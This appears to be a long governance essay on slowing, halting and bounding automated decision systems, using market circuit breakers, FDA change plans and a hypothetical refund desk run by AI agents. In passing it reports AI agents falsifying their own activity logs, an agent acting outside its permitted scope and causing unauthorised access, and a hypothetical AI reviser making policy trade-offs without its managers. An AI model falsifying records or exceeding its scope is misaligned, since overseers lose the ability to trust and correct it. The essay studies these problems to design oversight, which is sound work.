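On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already falling, an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The firm left the selling to a program, which was to keep its sales at 9% of all trading in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

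The firm took heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, much as the refund desk took the carrier's record as a sign that a parcel had arrived. But high-speed trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The extra trading made the program sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size, which took account of price and time, had lasted more than five hours.

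At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds to give buyers time to place orders. According to the exchange's operator, CME Group, the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, normally 0.25 points, had widened to 6.5. When trading resumed, the gap was back to 0.25 points, and the price then rose by more than 40 points.

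The five-second pause worked even though it was too short for anyone to diagnose the problem. The investment firm's program kept selling for several minutes afterward, but by then there were enough buyers. The people who had set the pause in advance had correctly foreseen that buyers might briefly disappear, and they did not need to foresee who would be selling or why.

The pause covered only futures. More than 20,000 share trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the shares' values moments earlier, some at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled those trades afterwards, which corrected individual outcomes they had failed to prevent.

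FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a big news event. A pause that ends automatically suits a disturbance that comes from the trading itself. If the cause is outside the market and outlasts the pause, prices may start falling again. A five-second pause at the refund desk would likewise be useless, because the carrier's records would still be misleading when the agents resumed.

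### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

In June 2010, a month after the crash, US regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved sharply. These pauses came only after a trade at an extreme price, so one mistaken trade could set them off. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes their replacement, "limit up-limit down", which the SEC approved in May 2012 and exchanges began using in April 2013. The new mechanism prevents trades outside a price band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If a stock has averaged $50 and its band is 5%, it can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

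The SEC also lowered the triggers for halting the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

On 24 August 2015, the price bands triggered 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold a basket of other investments and trade like shares.

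A safeguard in one place caused part of the trouble by removing information that traders needed in another. The New York Stock Exchange opens some stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35, five minutes into trading, it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Traders therefore had to price funds while many of the shares inside them had no current price from their main exchange. The late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracked Nasdaq shares also swung wildly in price, although all Nasdaq's shares had opened on time.

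Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, studied 926 of the funds for the SEC. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Funds whose prices usually moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved least with it. Investors wanting to leave the US market quickly might well sell those funds first. But Gerig and Murphy treat a pause as a sign of extreme price movement, and the number of pauses doesn't show whether the pauses made the movement worse.

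The evidence is better for a fault in how the rule set the middle of the band. If a security had no trades in the opening auction, the rule used the midpoint between the opening offers to buy and to sell, which could be far from a sensible price. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) says that the exchanges traced most halts to securities with no opening trade. The exchanges switched to the previous day's closing price on 18 July 2016, 329 days after the bad morning, so a rule that halts trading within seconds can take most of a year to revise.

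As a side effect of the correction, some securities were now blocked instead of paused, meaning that the best offer to buy or sell lay outside the band and nobody could accept it. Over the whole period from August 2014 to December 2016, an average of 141 blocks a day lasted at least five minutes, and about one in seven of those lasted five hours or more. Exchanges had a human override, which was to end a block by declaring a pause, but as of November 2016 none had ever used it. The harm was probably small, because most of these securities seldom traded.

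The halt for the whole market failed in another way that morning. A summary of an SEC research note, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints, says that the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 fell 7.8%, while the official index fell only 5.2%. For New York shares that had not yet opened, the index still used Friday's closing prices. It therefore never reached the 7% trigger. The policy-setters had provided for a fall of this size, but their measure of it was out of date. (It is unclear whether a halt would have helped, since by 9:40 the fund had climbed back above its opening price.)

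### China's four days with a circuit breaker

At the start of 2016 China introduced a market-wide trading halt, or *circuit breaker*, based on an index of 300 large shares. A 5% move in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day.

Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* reports that on 4 January the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m., trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the market closed for the day after six more minutes. It gives 9:42 a.m. as the time of the first halt on 7 January. DW reports that prices then reached the 7% limit one minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that night.

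Analysts told Fortune, in *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), that the triggers were too low and too close together. After the first halt, anyone who still wanted to sell knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. The US triggers at 7% and 13% are six points apart.

The regulator could have tested the triggers on past prices and found that they were too low and would often interrupt ordinary trading. Jamaica Gleaner's *World could face months of Chinese market aftershocks* (2016) cites a calculation by the research firm IHS Global Insight that the triggers would have halted trading 20 times in the last quarter of 2015 alone. Such a test can't show how traders will behave once the breaker exists.

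The breaker probably did not cause the whole slump. The regulator's spokesman said it was not the main reason, though its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". Shanghai's main index rose almost 2% on the first day without it, but one day's rise is weak evidence. The episode is a better example of quick revision, because the regulator removed its new rule after it had failed twice, within four days of the first failure.

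### Whether a nearby limit attracts prices

One explanation for what happened in China is the *magnet effect*, in which prices move faster towards a limit as they get closer to it. *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (2017) credits the theory to Subrahmanyam (1994). Regulators hope for the opposite, a *cooling-off effect*, in which traders calm down near a limit.

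*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model of a market to show how the magnet effect could work. Investors who hold shares during a halt can't sell them if bad news arrives. As a halt becomes more likely, holding shares becomes riskier, so some investors sell early and others will buy only at a lower price. The lower price makes a halt even more likely, which leads more investors to sell.

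Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that in E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020, prices became more volatile and further falls became more likely as the market approached the trigger. This matches the model. But the US market gets near the trigger only after a large fall that day, which can itself frighten traders, so it is hard to separate the effect of the circuit breaker from the effect of the fall.

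Other studies disagree. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that hit their price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings became six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the circuit breaker's trigger. By contrast, *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits in the Chinese* (2015) cites research on US treasury bond futures in which prices tended to turn back near the limit, but it finds no consensus on which effect dominates. *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* cites Zhang and Zhu (2014), who found a magnet effect at the upper limit and a cooling-off effect at the lower one.

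In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US market-wide trading halt was triggered four times in ten days. It had been triggered only once from 1988 through 2019. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March halts, which is evidence against a magnet effect. After the halts, selling pressure eased and trading became cheaper.

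A working group of exchanges and trading firms reached a similar conclusion in its *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). It judged that the halts had calmed the market without harming it, because prices became steadier after trading resumed. But nobody knows what would have happened on those days without a halt, and the group was judging its own system. On three of the four days, the market closed down by more than the 7% that had triggered the halt. That isn't necessarily a failure, since a halt is meant to give people time to think and provides no information about what shares are worth. Hui Chen, a co-author of the model, told Vereckey that there were no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the March halts, so it might have done fine without them.

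The group's report also shows why people need to rehearse a halt. While preparing for a test in 2019, the exchanges found they had different plans for reopening on the morning after a 20% fall. They agreed on one procedure in March 2020, the month of the four halts. Part of the system still depended on a telephone call, and CME staff stopped futures trading by hand about a minute after each halt in shares. About 4,400 contracts traded in those minutes.

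### A halt for the refund desk

Suppose the refund desk gets 1,000 claims a day about one carrier's missing parcels and normally refuses 300. After the carrier changes its records, the agents refuse 900. The managers have set a limit of 600 refusals per carrier per day, after which the carrier's claims go to clerks. If the change happens at midnight, the agents reach the limit after 16 hours, having made about 400 extra wrong refusals. Without a limit, they would make 12,600 over 21 days. About 11 clerks, spending five minutes on each claim, can handle all 1,000 claims a day until the managers have a new rule.

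The managers would need to foresee that refusals might rise for a bad reason, but they would not need to foresee the pick-up points. When the desk stopped refusing, it would still be carrying out a human decision under the test of foresight. A limit on the desk's total refusals would be simpler to write but could easily miss a change affecting one carrier.

They also have to decide how the halt ends. If it ended automatically each midnight, as a stock exchange's halt ends after a fixed time, the agents would make 400 extra wrong refusals every day, or 8,400 in 21 days. A person should have to lift the halt, because a carrier's new procedure will still be in effect the next morning. But someone must then be on duty to receive the call. If nobody responds, claims will pile up and the desk will have no better direction than before.

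What the desk does during a halt can also lead people to file claims that bring the halt on sooner. If the desk paid every claim automatically once refusals reached 600, a fraud ring could send in obviously false claims to trip the limit and then collect on the rest. If it froze all payments after paying out a fixed sum each day, honest customers who heard about the limit would hurry to claim before others did. If the desk sends the claims to clerks instead, neither group has much reason to act this way.

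Before switching the limit on, the managers should test it against last year's records. If it would have tripped every January, they can raise it for January or hire more clerks that month. They should also count refusals from the agents' own log as they happen, because with a weekly report, a 16-hour halt would take days.

### Changes approved in advance

During a halt, customers have to wait while people work out a new policy, but people can sometimes work it out beforehand. Since December 2022, for example, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve certain changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Normally, a manufacturer has to apply again if a software change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. With a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA reviews possible changes as part of an application for the device, and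 the manufacturer can later make them without applying again.

The FDA's guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), asks for these parts:

- A description of each planned change, including whether it will be automatic and whether every copy of the device will get it.
- A protocol that sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and introduce the update. It includes the pass marks and what happens if the new version misses them.
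- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination, with the steps that will keep the risks under control.

For example, the maker of a program that looks for bleeding on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The maker would state in the plan how many scans from that brand it needs, who will label them, and how many bleeds the new version must find. If the new version fails, hospitals keep the old one. The maker couldn't use the plan to make the program look for tumours, because the device has to stay within its intended use.

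Most AI devices still have no such plan. When the FDA issued this guidance in December 2024, it had authorised about a thousand of them, nearly all without one. A plan also helps only with changes that the maker can describe precisely enough to test. Before 2020, the maker of a sepsis alert system could have planned to retrain the system whenever alerts rose sharply, but couldn't have specified how the new version should treat patients with a disease nobody had seen.

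At the refund desk, the policy-setters could approve a spare rule for missing parcels in advance. Under this rule, agents would ask the pick-up point for confirmation before refusing a claim. It would take effect if more than five of the 20 customers staff phone each day had not received a parcel marked as delivered. Approving the rule in advance would remove the seven-day decision lag. Even if recognition still took 12 days and installation two, the desk would make 600 × 14 = 8,400 extra wrong refusals instead of 12,600. The total lag would equal the 14-day repair time, so staff could still correct all of these refusals if they acted at once. With daily phone calls, recognition should take far less than 12 days.

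This preserves more human direction than a halt does, because people have chosen both the new policy and when to abandon the old one. But they chose it without knowing the circumstances. If the pick-up point turns out to confirm every parcel automatically, the spare rule would fail just as the old one did, and managers who believed they had fixed the problem might stop checking. Staff therefore need to keep phoning customers after the spare rule takes effect.

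A plan can also become outdated while nobody is using it. The shop's spare rule may refer to a phone line that the pick-up company closed last spring. Testing the rule on a few claims every month would reveal this with little effort.

### Instructions that expire

Halts and spare rules require someone to have foreseen roughly what might go wrong, while an end date requires only the assumption that something will. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that organisations keep a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, and no more permissions than that purpose needs. The agent stops on a set date unless someone renews it, just as a law with a sunset clause lapses unless it is renewed.

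Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that an agent stores its instruction but not the reason for it, and keeps running after the person who gave the instruction has moved on. In the rough survey they cite, only one organisation in five had a process for retiring agents. They also want monitoring software to record the agent's actions, because OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs during the 2026 incident. An owner who renewed an agent based on its own report might be relying on false evidence.

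If Knight Capital had set its disused Power Peg code's permission to send orders to expire in 2004, nobody would have asked to renew it, and the code could not have traded in 2012.

End dates help much less when a rule that people still want shifts. Suppose the refund rule comes up for renewal every 90 days. A shift can happen at any time, so the average wait for the next renewal is 45 days, more than twice the shop's existing revision lag. To catch the shift within the 14 days it has to reopen claims, the shop would have to renew the rule at least every two weeks. For a shop with 40 policies, that means 1,040 renewals a year, or four every working day, and the owners would soon approve them without looking.

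How often a policy must be renewed should therefore depend on how much harm it can do before anyone notices. The power to refuse missing-parcel claims might lapse after two weeks unless renewed, while the wording of the agents' greeting could last a year. Renewal should also require fresh evidence. An owner who had to attach the results of the latest calls to customers would have seen the missing parcels at the next renewal after the shift. Deciding then to renew the power or let it lapse would be good evidence that someone had chosen the policy, which a signature alone is not.

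The shop also needs to know what will stop if an owner forgets to renew. In December 2018, millions of customers of O2, a British network, lost mobile data for most of a day, which nobody had intended, because a certificate had expired in software from the equipment maker Ericsson. At the refund desk, only the power to refuse should lapse. Clerks should then handle the affected claims, and the owner should get a reminder a week before the lapse.

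### Slowing the operation down

None of these remedies helps with a shift that nobody foresaw and that does its damage between renewals. The shop can limit that damage by deciding fewer claims. If it wants no more than 2,000 extra wrong decisions during a 21-day lag, and expects a bad shift to raise the error rate by three percentage points, the formula for extra errors gives

claims per day = 2,000 ÷ (0.03 × 21) ≈ 3,175

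The cap is useful because the managers can set it without knowing what will go wrong. They only need to estimate how bad a shift could be and how long they will take to respond. If the error rate rose by six points instead of three, the same cap would allow 4,000 extra errors.

But the desk gets 20,000 claims a day, so 16,825 would have to go elsewhere. If they waited, the queue would hold about 353,000 claims after 21 days. If clerks handled them, the shop would need 176 clerks. If those clerks simply followed the written rule, they would refuse the same honest customers as the agents did, so the cap would reduce the agents' errors without reducing the shop's total.

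The managers can get the same protection while limiting fewer decisions if they know which ones are risky. Extra errors affect 60% of the 1,000 daily claims about this carrier's missing parcels, so capping those claims at 158 a day is enough. The table compares the options, assuming that clerks investigate each claim and get it right.

| Arrangement | Extra wrong decisions in 21 days | Permanent errors | Clerks needed |
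|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, claims reopen for 14 days | 12,600 | 4,200 | None |
| Agents decide 3,175 claims a day | 2,000 | 670 | 176 |
| Agents decide 158 of this carrier's missing-parcel claims a day | 2,000 | 660 | 9 |
| No cap, claims reopen for 30 days | 12,600 | None, if staff reopen them | None until the correction |

Under either cap, the desk keeps making the same mistake for 21 days, and the refusals from the first week still become final before the new rule arrives. A cap limits the harm by reducing the number of customers affected, but by the tests of direction, it does not restore human direction of their cases.

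The last row is the least disruptive way to restore it. The agents work as fast as before, but the shop waits longer before making a refusal final. A change of mind on day 21 can then help every customer, though they will have waited for their money. Where possible, managers should slow down only the irreversible step. A bank's agents, for example, could approve payments at once and release the large ones after a day. This doesn't work for actions that can't be undone once the agent takes them, such as publishing a customer's address. For those, a cap or a person's approval may be the only options.

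Slowing an operation also helps against growing errors if it lengthens their doubling time. If people copied the refund trick only after seeing a friend get paid, taking five times as long to pay every claim would lengthen a three-day doubling time to about 15 days. That is just inside the limit for a 21-day lag, with no safety margin.

In September 2026 Davenport proposed a blunter limit, a ban on large swarms of agents working together. Such a ban would cover operations like the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, whose output no person could read in a lifetime. The number of agents is a poor measure of how much faster an operation moves than its managers can. The refund desk decides about 14 claims a minute. If each takes 30 seconds, seven agents can do all the work, too few for any plausible ban on large swarms to cover. A company could also evade the ban by replacing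 many slow agents with a few fast ones. A limit on decisions per day, or on the harm possible within one revision lag, would be harder to evade this way and would also apply to the refund desk.

### Releasing changes in stages

A *staged release* slows only what is new. The organisation applies a new model or rule to a small share of cases, checks the results and then extends it. Suppose the shop's new agents get 4% of claims wrong instead of 1%. If they decide 200 claims a day and two clerks check them all, the cumulative-sum test should raise an alarm after about 2.2 days, when the agents will have made about 13 extra errors. If they had taken over the whole desk and the clerks had checked the same number of claims, they would have made about 1,300 extra errors by the time of the alarm.

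A small initial release has to exercise the part that might fail. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but didn't use it for live orders until all eight servers were supposed to have it, so the staged installation didn't reveal that a technician had missed one. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o did well in a small trial with users because the trial didn't measure flattery.

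Staging doesn't protect against the carrier's change either, because that change happened outside the shop and affected every claim at once. Staging can even delay the fix. If the shop tried its corrected rule on 1% of claims for two days and 10% for another two, the old rule would cause about 2,270 more wrong refusals during those four days. The managers can avoid this by suspending the old rule first and having clerks handle the claims while the replacement is tested.

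In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a similar delay for the company's own research in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make AI more capable). Without a wait, a new model could start speeding up the development of its successor before people had learned much about the new model. The wait applies only to capabilities research, and researchers can keep using the previous model. If a company produced a new model every 90 days, it would be unable to use its newest model for this research about 16% of the time.

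The value of those 14 days depends on what people do in them and whether their findings can extend the wait. OpenAI needed about two months in 2026 to understand what the first signs of its agents' unauthorised activity meant, so a similar problem could easily take longer than 14 days to understand. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company name the checks it must complete before the next step. Combining the two would mean waiting at least 14 days, and longer if the checks were unfinished. A fixed wait alone has the practical advantage that nobody can shorten it by declaring a hasty review complete.

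### When rivals and attackers keep going

Slowing down is a greater disadvantage when competitors do not. If the refund desk takes a week over each claim, some customers will move to a shop that pays in a minute. Attackers can also use a cap to harm the people it protects. A fraud ring that sends 5,000 claims a day to a desk capped at 3,175 can fill the queue by itself and delay honest customers' claims. The shop can limit the number of claims from each account, though the ring may respond by opening more accounts.

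A cap on total actions may be the wrong remedy for a defensive operation. Agents that block break-ins to a company's network have to act more often when attacks increase. If they reach a daily limit at noon, they can't block any more attacks that day. It would be safer to let the agents block suspicious connections at full speed, since staff can undo a block, and make them wait for approval before deleting anything.

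During the Flash Crash of 2010, the New York Stock Exchange switched many of its stocks to slower trading that relied partly on people, while other exchanges carried on at full speed. Orders could go to those exchanges instead, including some where few buyers were left. The price bands introduced later avoid this because, as Gerig and Murphy note, a pause applies to every exchange and to off-exchange trading. One regulator could impose that rule on all the exchanges.

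No regulator can set such halts or limits for the companies building frontier AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company which pauses alone could lose years of work and its place among the leaders without making the world safer. They quote Amodei's view that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much companies in democracies can slow down. Investors add to the pressure. By one estimate the paper cites, Anthropic had entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing capacity in the 11 months to August 2026. Many of these agreements last for years, and Anthropic will have to pay for much of the capacity however carefully it proceeds.

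This is a stronger argument against a long pause than against a short wait, a halt or an end date, any of which a company can adopt alone without giving up much. For longer delays, Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the 1987 agreement by the United States and the Soviet Union to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. A slower pace of AI research would be harder to check in at least one way. Inspectors can count missiles at a site, but they would need trustworthy records of what a new model had been doing to find out whether a company had kept it out of its research for 14 days.

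## Letting AI systems revise the rules between human reviews

Halts, caps and waiting periods protect customers by making the refund desk do less. The managers could instead keep the desk running at full speed and let an AI system, here called the *reviser*, change the agents' working rules between reviews. People would set bounds on these changes and revise those bounds at their own meetings. This allows more flexibility than approving a single change in advance, because the reviser can adopt any rule within the bounds, including one nobody has thought of yet.

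At the refund desk, the managers might let the reviser choose what evidence the agents need before refusing a missing-parcel claim. The reviser could not change what the shop owes a customer or shorten the 14 days for reopening claims.

### Nested control

Engineers call this arrangement *nested control*. An outer loop sets a target, and a faster inner loop keeps the process close to it. For example, a householder may set a thermostat to 20°C and leave it there for months. If somebody opens a window, the thermostat turns up the heating within minutes. The householder only needs to change the setting when 20°C stops being the right temperature, perhaps because a new baby needs a warmer room. The outer loop therefore only has to keep up with changes in the right target, which can be much slower than the changes the inner loop corrects for.

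Pilots' work changed in the same way. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes how autopilots and electronic flight controls turned pilots from direct operators into "parameter adjusters", who set boundaries and leave the details to the machine.

The AI reviser has to adjust the rule clearly faster than the managers do, or both may correct the same error. Suppose the desk refuses 100 too many claims a day, and the reviser and the managers each loosen the rule enough to approve 100 more. The desk then approves 100 too many. The managers should wait to see the effect of the reviser's change before making their own. The reviser also needs recent results. Under Friedman's condition, changing the rule every day could make a swing worse if the reviser learns outcomes 30 days late.

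The inner loop also has to measure the right thing. A thermostat above a radiator might read four degrees too high and keep the room at 16°C while displaying 20°C. Similarly, a reviser that checked refusals against the carrier's record would find nothing wrong with the refund desk. One that used the clerks' 200 daily audits would raise an alarm after 2.2 days on average. If it then took an hour to find and install the right rule, the desk would make about 1,350 extra wrong refusals instead of 12,600.

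Suppose the reviser deals with four shifts in five this quickly, and the rest wait 21 days for the managers, as they do now:

average lag = 0.8 × 2.2 + 0.2 × 21 ≈ 6 days

That is less than a third of the present lag. But about 70% of the remaining lag comes from the one shift in five that the reviser can't handle, so the managers' speed still matters a lot.

### The levels of monetary policy

Central banks have long used nested control, with people at every level. In the United States the levels look like this:

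| Level | What it sets | Usual time between revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | The mandate: maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates | Same goals since 1977 |
| The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, in its framework reviews | What the mandate means in practice, such as 2% inflation | About 5 years |
| The same committee, at its regular meetings | A target range for the interest rate on overnight loans between banks | About 6.5 weeks |
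| The trading desk at the New York Fed | The loans and trades that keep the rate in that range | 1 working day |

On 17 September 2019, a shortage of cash pushed the overnight rate to 2.30%, just above the committee's ceiling of 2.25%. The trading desk lent $53 billion that morning under its standing instructions, without needing Congress to act, and the rate was back at the ceiling the next day.

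The same desk kept the rate near zero throughout 2021, as the committee had instructed. Consumer price inflation reached 5% in May 2021 and 7.9% in February 2022, and the committee first raised the rate in March 2022. Economists disagree about how much an earlier rise would have helped. The inner loop followed its target almost perfectly, but the committee could not learn from this that the target was out of date.

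The comparison with an AI reviser fails in several ways. The trading desk aims at a single published number calculated from actual loans. The refund desk is meant to pay people whose parcels are missing, and nobody can look up each morning how well it is doing that. The committee also makes one main decision at each of its eight regular meetings a year and publishes the votes, so outsiders can examine every change, whereas an AI reviser could change dozens of rules in a day.

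The people at the trading desk also know roughly what the committee is trying to achieve, and they could call the committee if an instruction led to something absurd. An AI reviser may have only the written target and the data its designers chose to give it.

Even people who share a profession have to interpret their instructions, though. Congress asked for "stable prices", and in 2012 the committee announced, without a vote in Congress, that this meant 2% inflation. In Britain the government sets the target, and the governor of the Bank of England has to write it an open letter whenever inflation is more than one percentage point away from 2%. A shop could adopt a similar rule. If the clerks' audits showed that errors had stayed above 2% for a week, the reviser would have to stop making changes and the managers would have to meet, whatever the reviser's own measurements showed.

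### Proposals for AI oversight of AI

Emre Kazim, who co-founded the AI governance company Holistic AI, argues in *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) that people can't supervise systems that make millions of decisions, because failures spread before anyone notices them. Kazim wants separate AI systems to monitor them, with every action logged and reversible. People would still define the rules and thresholds, so the proposal doesn't extend to letting AI systems revise them. The article offers no measurements of how well this works, and Kazim's company would benefit if readers agreed.

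The analyst Jason Bloomberg calls the same delay "governance lag" but reaches a different conclusion in SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026). Bloomberg thinks AI-run controls are difficult and expensive and work only part of the time, and would never let agents make decisions that directly affect the business. That would rule out the refund desk, with or without a reviser. Bloomberg's point that limits on agents tend to erode, because the business keeps wanting more speed and fewer staff, is more useful to a shop that already has such a desk.

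In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) propose a full design with five layers. They cite a case in which attackers using AI moved from one computer to another inside a network in 27 seconds, too fast for a person to read an alert and respond. Their software would find the AI systems in use, score the risk of each interaction, and permit, modify, block or escalate it, ideally within a tenth of a second. It would also keep a record that nobody could secretly alter. The top layer would analyze the results and recommend policy changes, such as dropping a rule that raises too many false alarms.

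Nobody has built a prototype, so there are no test results. The paper instead considers how the design would have handled three past incidents. In one, an agent at Meta posted unrequested advice on an internal forum, which led to engineers gaining access to systems they weren't authorised to see. The paper estimates that its design would have caught the post in under a second, but this assumes the software would have recognised the post as outside the agent's permitted scope.

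The design's fast layers would not have helped the refund desk, because every wrong refusal complied with the shop's policy. Only the top layer could have helped, and there the paper is unclear about who has the final say. It says that this layer recommends updates, but it also cites earlier work on "autonomous policy adjustment" as a precedent. At the refund desk, the difference is large:

| Arrangement | Lag | Extra wrong refusals |
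|---|---|---|
| People find the problem and revise the rule | 21 days | 12,600 |
| AI finds the problem from audits, people approve and install the new rule | 11.2 days | 6,700 |
| AI finds the problem from audits and changes the rule within bounds | 2.2 days | 1,350 |
| AI may change the rule, but checks refusals against the carrier's record | 21 days or more | 12,600 or more |

(The halt at 600 refusals would have done better still, with about 400, but the shop would have needed clerks.)

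Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi admit that using AI to govern AI creates a "recursive oversight challenge", because the governing system can be wrong too. They propose that authorised people set the policies, thresholds and exceptions, but this protects the shop only while those settings suit the conditions.

### What companies do now

Companies are already reviewing fewer individual AI actions. Krishna (2026), in *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI*, reports a survey by JumpCloud, which sells IT management software. In six months, the share of organisations that required a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25%, and the share that let AI take such actions without human involvement rose from 11% to 26%. Vendor surveys deserve some caution, and this one covers actions, not rules. But where people stop checking actions, they rely more on the rules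 to control what AI does.

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, the company's report on its own staff, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 the agents employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. They describe human attention as the bottleneck and say staff have turned to "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that agents were waiting for a person during 80% of session time.

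The 22% figure covers sessions in which an employee works with Claude, not AI systems managing other AI systems. 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, explains that an automatic classifier labeled 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. A chat counted as meta-work if it involved writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning or reviewing for other agents, monitoring them, or documenting how to work. So people are spending more of their sessions on something like setting policy, but the figure doesn't measure how often a rule changed without anyone's approval.

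Some examples come closer to delegated revision. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points to an agent that sorts other agents' requests for attention and an agent that reviews another's output. Hochstein also relays an estimate that someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a 168-hour week. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (2026) presents a pattern that the software company Warp devised for developing agents that improve themselves.

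People still make most of the planning decisions, at least in programming. *coding agents reward expertise* summarises an Anthropic study in which users made about 70% of the planning decisions in a typical session, such as what to build and when the work was finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry it out. That is roughly the division that nested control needs, although Claude already made nearly a third of the planning decisions.

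### Whether distant reasons can govern

The argument for a reviser follows from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's view that people's more remote reasons can control a system. When a carrier changes its records, the desk takes 21 days to respond to the shop's purpose without a reviser, and about two days with a good one. The desk does what people want sooner, even though fewer people make decisions in those two days. This weakens the worry about "very loose reins" here, because the reviser makes the desk respond more closely to the shop's purpose.

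The argument against this is that the reviser acts on its own reading of that purpose. Passi and Singh point out that people who give an agent a goal also give it room to decide how to pursue it, and that its choices can depart from the goal. Suppose the managers tell the reviser to keep wrong refusals low without letting fraud rise. It finds that customers with many past orders seldom lie, so it pays them at once and makes new customers wait ten days for a check. This stays within every bound, but the reviser did it without asking the managers, who might find it sensible or might think it unfair to new customers.

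Kozlovski's account implies that there is no fact about which option the managers want until they commit to one. If so, a more accurate reading wouldn't settle this, and a reviser that picks an option has in effect made the commitment for them. It would be safer to let the reviser correct plain mistakes of fact, such as what "delivered" means, but require it to bring any new trade-off between fraud, fairness and waiting time to the managers.

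Conditions can also change in a way that makes the bounds wrong, and the bounds then lag behind conditions just as the rules did. Suppose the bounds let the reviser accept a customer's photograph of an empty doorstep as evidence that a parcel never came. If customers learn to fake such photographs, the reviser may go on accepting them until the managers notice and agree on new bounds.

The shop could add a second reviser to adjust the bounds of the first. However many revisers it added, managers would still have to revise the bounds of the last one, but they would do so less often with each addition because fewer shifts reach each higher level. If shifts come every 90 days and each reviser deals with four in five of those that reach it, managers would have to handle a shift every 450 days with one reviser and every 2,250 days, or about six years, with two.

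That seems like a good result, but no AI system in the shop could handle those shifts. When such a shift comes, the managers may not have written a refund rule for years.

### Overseers who lose the skill to oversee

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI erodes the abilities that supervision requires. They build on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare cases when they must step in.

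Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers who supervised coding agents tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other research they cite found that people who rely on AI practise less critical thinking and become worse at noticing anomalies. They also warn that if developers count a tired person's quick approval as a success, later training can favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next person's approval quicker still.

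None of the findings they discuss comes from managers who review changes to refund rules, and some are only early evidence. But the mechanism they describe fits such managers well, because a better reviser would leave them with less to do. The earlier calculation shows how much skill the managers could lose before the reviser no longer shortened the average lag. If the reviser handles four out of five shifts in 2.2 days each, the average lag returns to 21 days once the managers take about 96 days to handle each of the others. That could happen if they stop looking at claims because the reviser has always worked well.

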